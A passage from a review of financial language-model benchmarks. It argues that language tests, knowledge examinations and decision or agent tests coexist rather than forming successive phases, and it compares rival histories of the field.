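The early work on PhraseBank, like that of Kogan and colleagues and of Xu and Cohen, used programs trained for a single purpose, not models that answer prompts, so this is no reason to exclude only the forecasting studies. If datasets from before the current models count, risk prediction in 2009 precedes the sentiment labels of 2013. If only tests of prompted models count, the history is very short, and forecasting still comes before the examination. BloombergGPT's language tests date from March 2023. In April, *The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023) tested ChatGPT on price direction, including on Xu and Cohen's data, without solved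 examples. In June, *PIXIU* combined four kinds of language task with price prediction in one benchmark. The FinEval examination followed in August.

### The case for a sequence

The three-phase account is still partly right. Many of the early public datasets for financial text tested language, and FLUE, the 2022 suite, consisted entirely of language tasks. Large examination benchmarks such as FinEval came later, and most tests in which an agent trades or works through a folder of documents came later still.

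Researchers' interests also moved in this direction. Xie and colleagues complained that most existing benchmarks centred on language processing. Of the five they compared with FinBen, only PIXIU had any risk management or forecasting tasks, and none had a decision-making task. Lei and colleagues called the first release of CFBenchmark the basic version and planned an advanced one that would test models in more depth.

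Some researchers cited the shortcomings of one kind of test as a reason for building another. Yang and colleagues considered tests of identifying names, sentiment and events inadequate for judging whether a model could do high-level office work in finance, so they built a benchmark from Chinese accountancy and CFA questions. Chen and colleagues, who built StockBench, argued that fixed sets of questions do not reflect trading, which involves repeated decisions under changing conditions.

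These complaints are about relevance and don't show that models had already mastered the older tests. BloombergGPT's low PhraseBank score and the results on CFBenchmark show that models clearly had not mastered them in 2023. FinBen's trading test also came out more than a year before models passed Level III of the CFA examinations. High scores may have encouraged researchers to build the decision tests of 2025 and 2026, but they can't explain the first decision tests.

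The tests that developers report when they launch a model also suggest what they consider important. Lin and colleagues counted the financial tests published with BloombergGPT. Two of the five public tests and five of the 12 internal ones tested sentiment. This fits the idea that language tasks dominated in early 2023, though Bloomberg sells financial news and so has its own reasons to care about sentiment. To show a shift, researchers would need to do the same count for models launched in later years.

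The clearest change is in the form of the tasks. Kogan and colleagues could test risk prediction in 2009 because their program had to produce only one number for each report. An assignment like the Corliss valuation became possible only once models could use tools and work in many steps. Agent tasks therefore arrived late, when tests of market and risk judgement already existed.

### Rival histories

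Other researchers have divided the same history differently:

| Account | Earliest | Next | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | General language tasks | Specialised knowledge | Complex decisions |
| Yang and colleagues | Understanding text (FLUE) | Generating answers (FinQA, ConvFinQA) | Examinations (FinEval) |
| Zhong and colleagues | Single abilities (FLUE, FinQA) | Broad suites (PIXIU, FinBen, FinEval) | Realistic professional applications |

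The two rival groupings also depart from the order of publication. Yang and colleagues put FinQA (2021) in a later group than FLUE (2022). Zhong and colleagues place FinanceReasoning (2025) among the tests of single abilities, the group before the one that contains PIXIU (2023).

Yang and colleagues place FinEval at the end of their history, Dou and colleagues place it in the middle, and Zhong and colleagues group it with FinBen. Each history also leads towards the benchmark its paper introduces: an examination, a test of reasoning, and a test of the separate operations in a risk review. This is reasonable because a section on related work is supposed to explain why a new paper is needed, but it makes the final stage of such a history a poor guide to what stage the whole field has reached.

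Lin and colleagues place exploration in 2023, readiness in 2024 and governance in 2025. The stages come from the changing themes of meetings between a Columbia University laboratory and its industry partners, so they are better evidence of what those partners discussed than of which tests researchers built.

### Periods, a ladder or coexisting kinds

The three phases are not separate periods, because researchers have kept building earlier kinds of test after later kinds arrived. Nie and colleagues published CFinBench, a large new examination, five months after FinBen. FLaME, a new suite made up mostly of language tasks, appeared in 2025, and JFinBench added new examinations in November 2026. Old tests also remain in use. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (2025) used Xu and Cohen's data seven years after its release and reported a Matthews correlation coefficient of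 0.11, which it describes as the best result without external or artificial data. The weaker claim that the share of new tests devoted to decisions has grown may well be true, but confirming it would take a count of new benchmarks by year.

Regardless of their dates, the phases could instead form a ladder, in which knowledge presupposes language and decisions presuppose both. Dou and colleagues come close to this view when they call knowledge necessary but not sufficient for reasoning. It is often right within a single task. For example, an agent that misread the Corliss contracts could hardly have found the best price except by luck.

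Some models do badly on tests from an earlier phase and well on tests from a later one, which shouldn't happen if the three phases are a sequence of tests. Mistral Large 4 did far worse than GPT-6 Astra on the Japanese examinations but slightly better on research in US company filings, which didn't require knowledge of Japanese tax law. A random forest, which can't read text, had the best fraud detection score in EDINET-Bench. The model that trades in InvestorBench gets its sentiment labels from another model. A program can therefore do well in a later phase without a skill from an earlier one if the task doesn't need that skill or supplies its results.

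The low correlations that Zhong and colleagues found between review operations are weaker evidence against the ladder, because the ladder allows two models with equal knowledge to differ widely in how they use it. A ladder would also explain why knowledge scores were useful for shortlisting models.

*FinDABench* (2024), a test of financial data analysis, ranks its tasks in three levels, from foundational ability through reasoning to technical skill. GPT-4 scored 10% on calculations from company reports, a foundational task, but had an F1 of 58% on detecting fraudulent reports, a reasoning task. The calculations come from a partly translated version of ConvFinQA, and Xie and colleagues list GPT-4 at 76% on the original. Translation or the form of the answers probably caused much of the low score, so the result is weak evidence about whether fraud detection depends on arithmetic.

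The best reading is that the three phases are coexisting kinds of test. This explains why PIXIU could combine language and forecasting tasks from the start, and why FinEval could add agent tasks without dropping its examination. It also fits the fact that firms that only need to sort news still use cheap language tests. This reading is easier to satisfy than the other two because it predicts that researchers will keep building all three kinds, but not which kind will grow fastest. Several years without new language tests or examinations would count against it.
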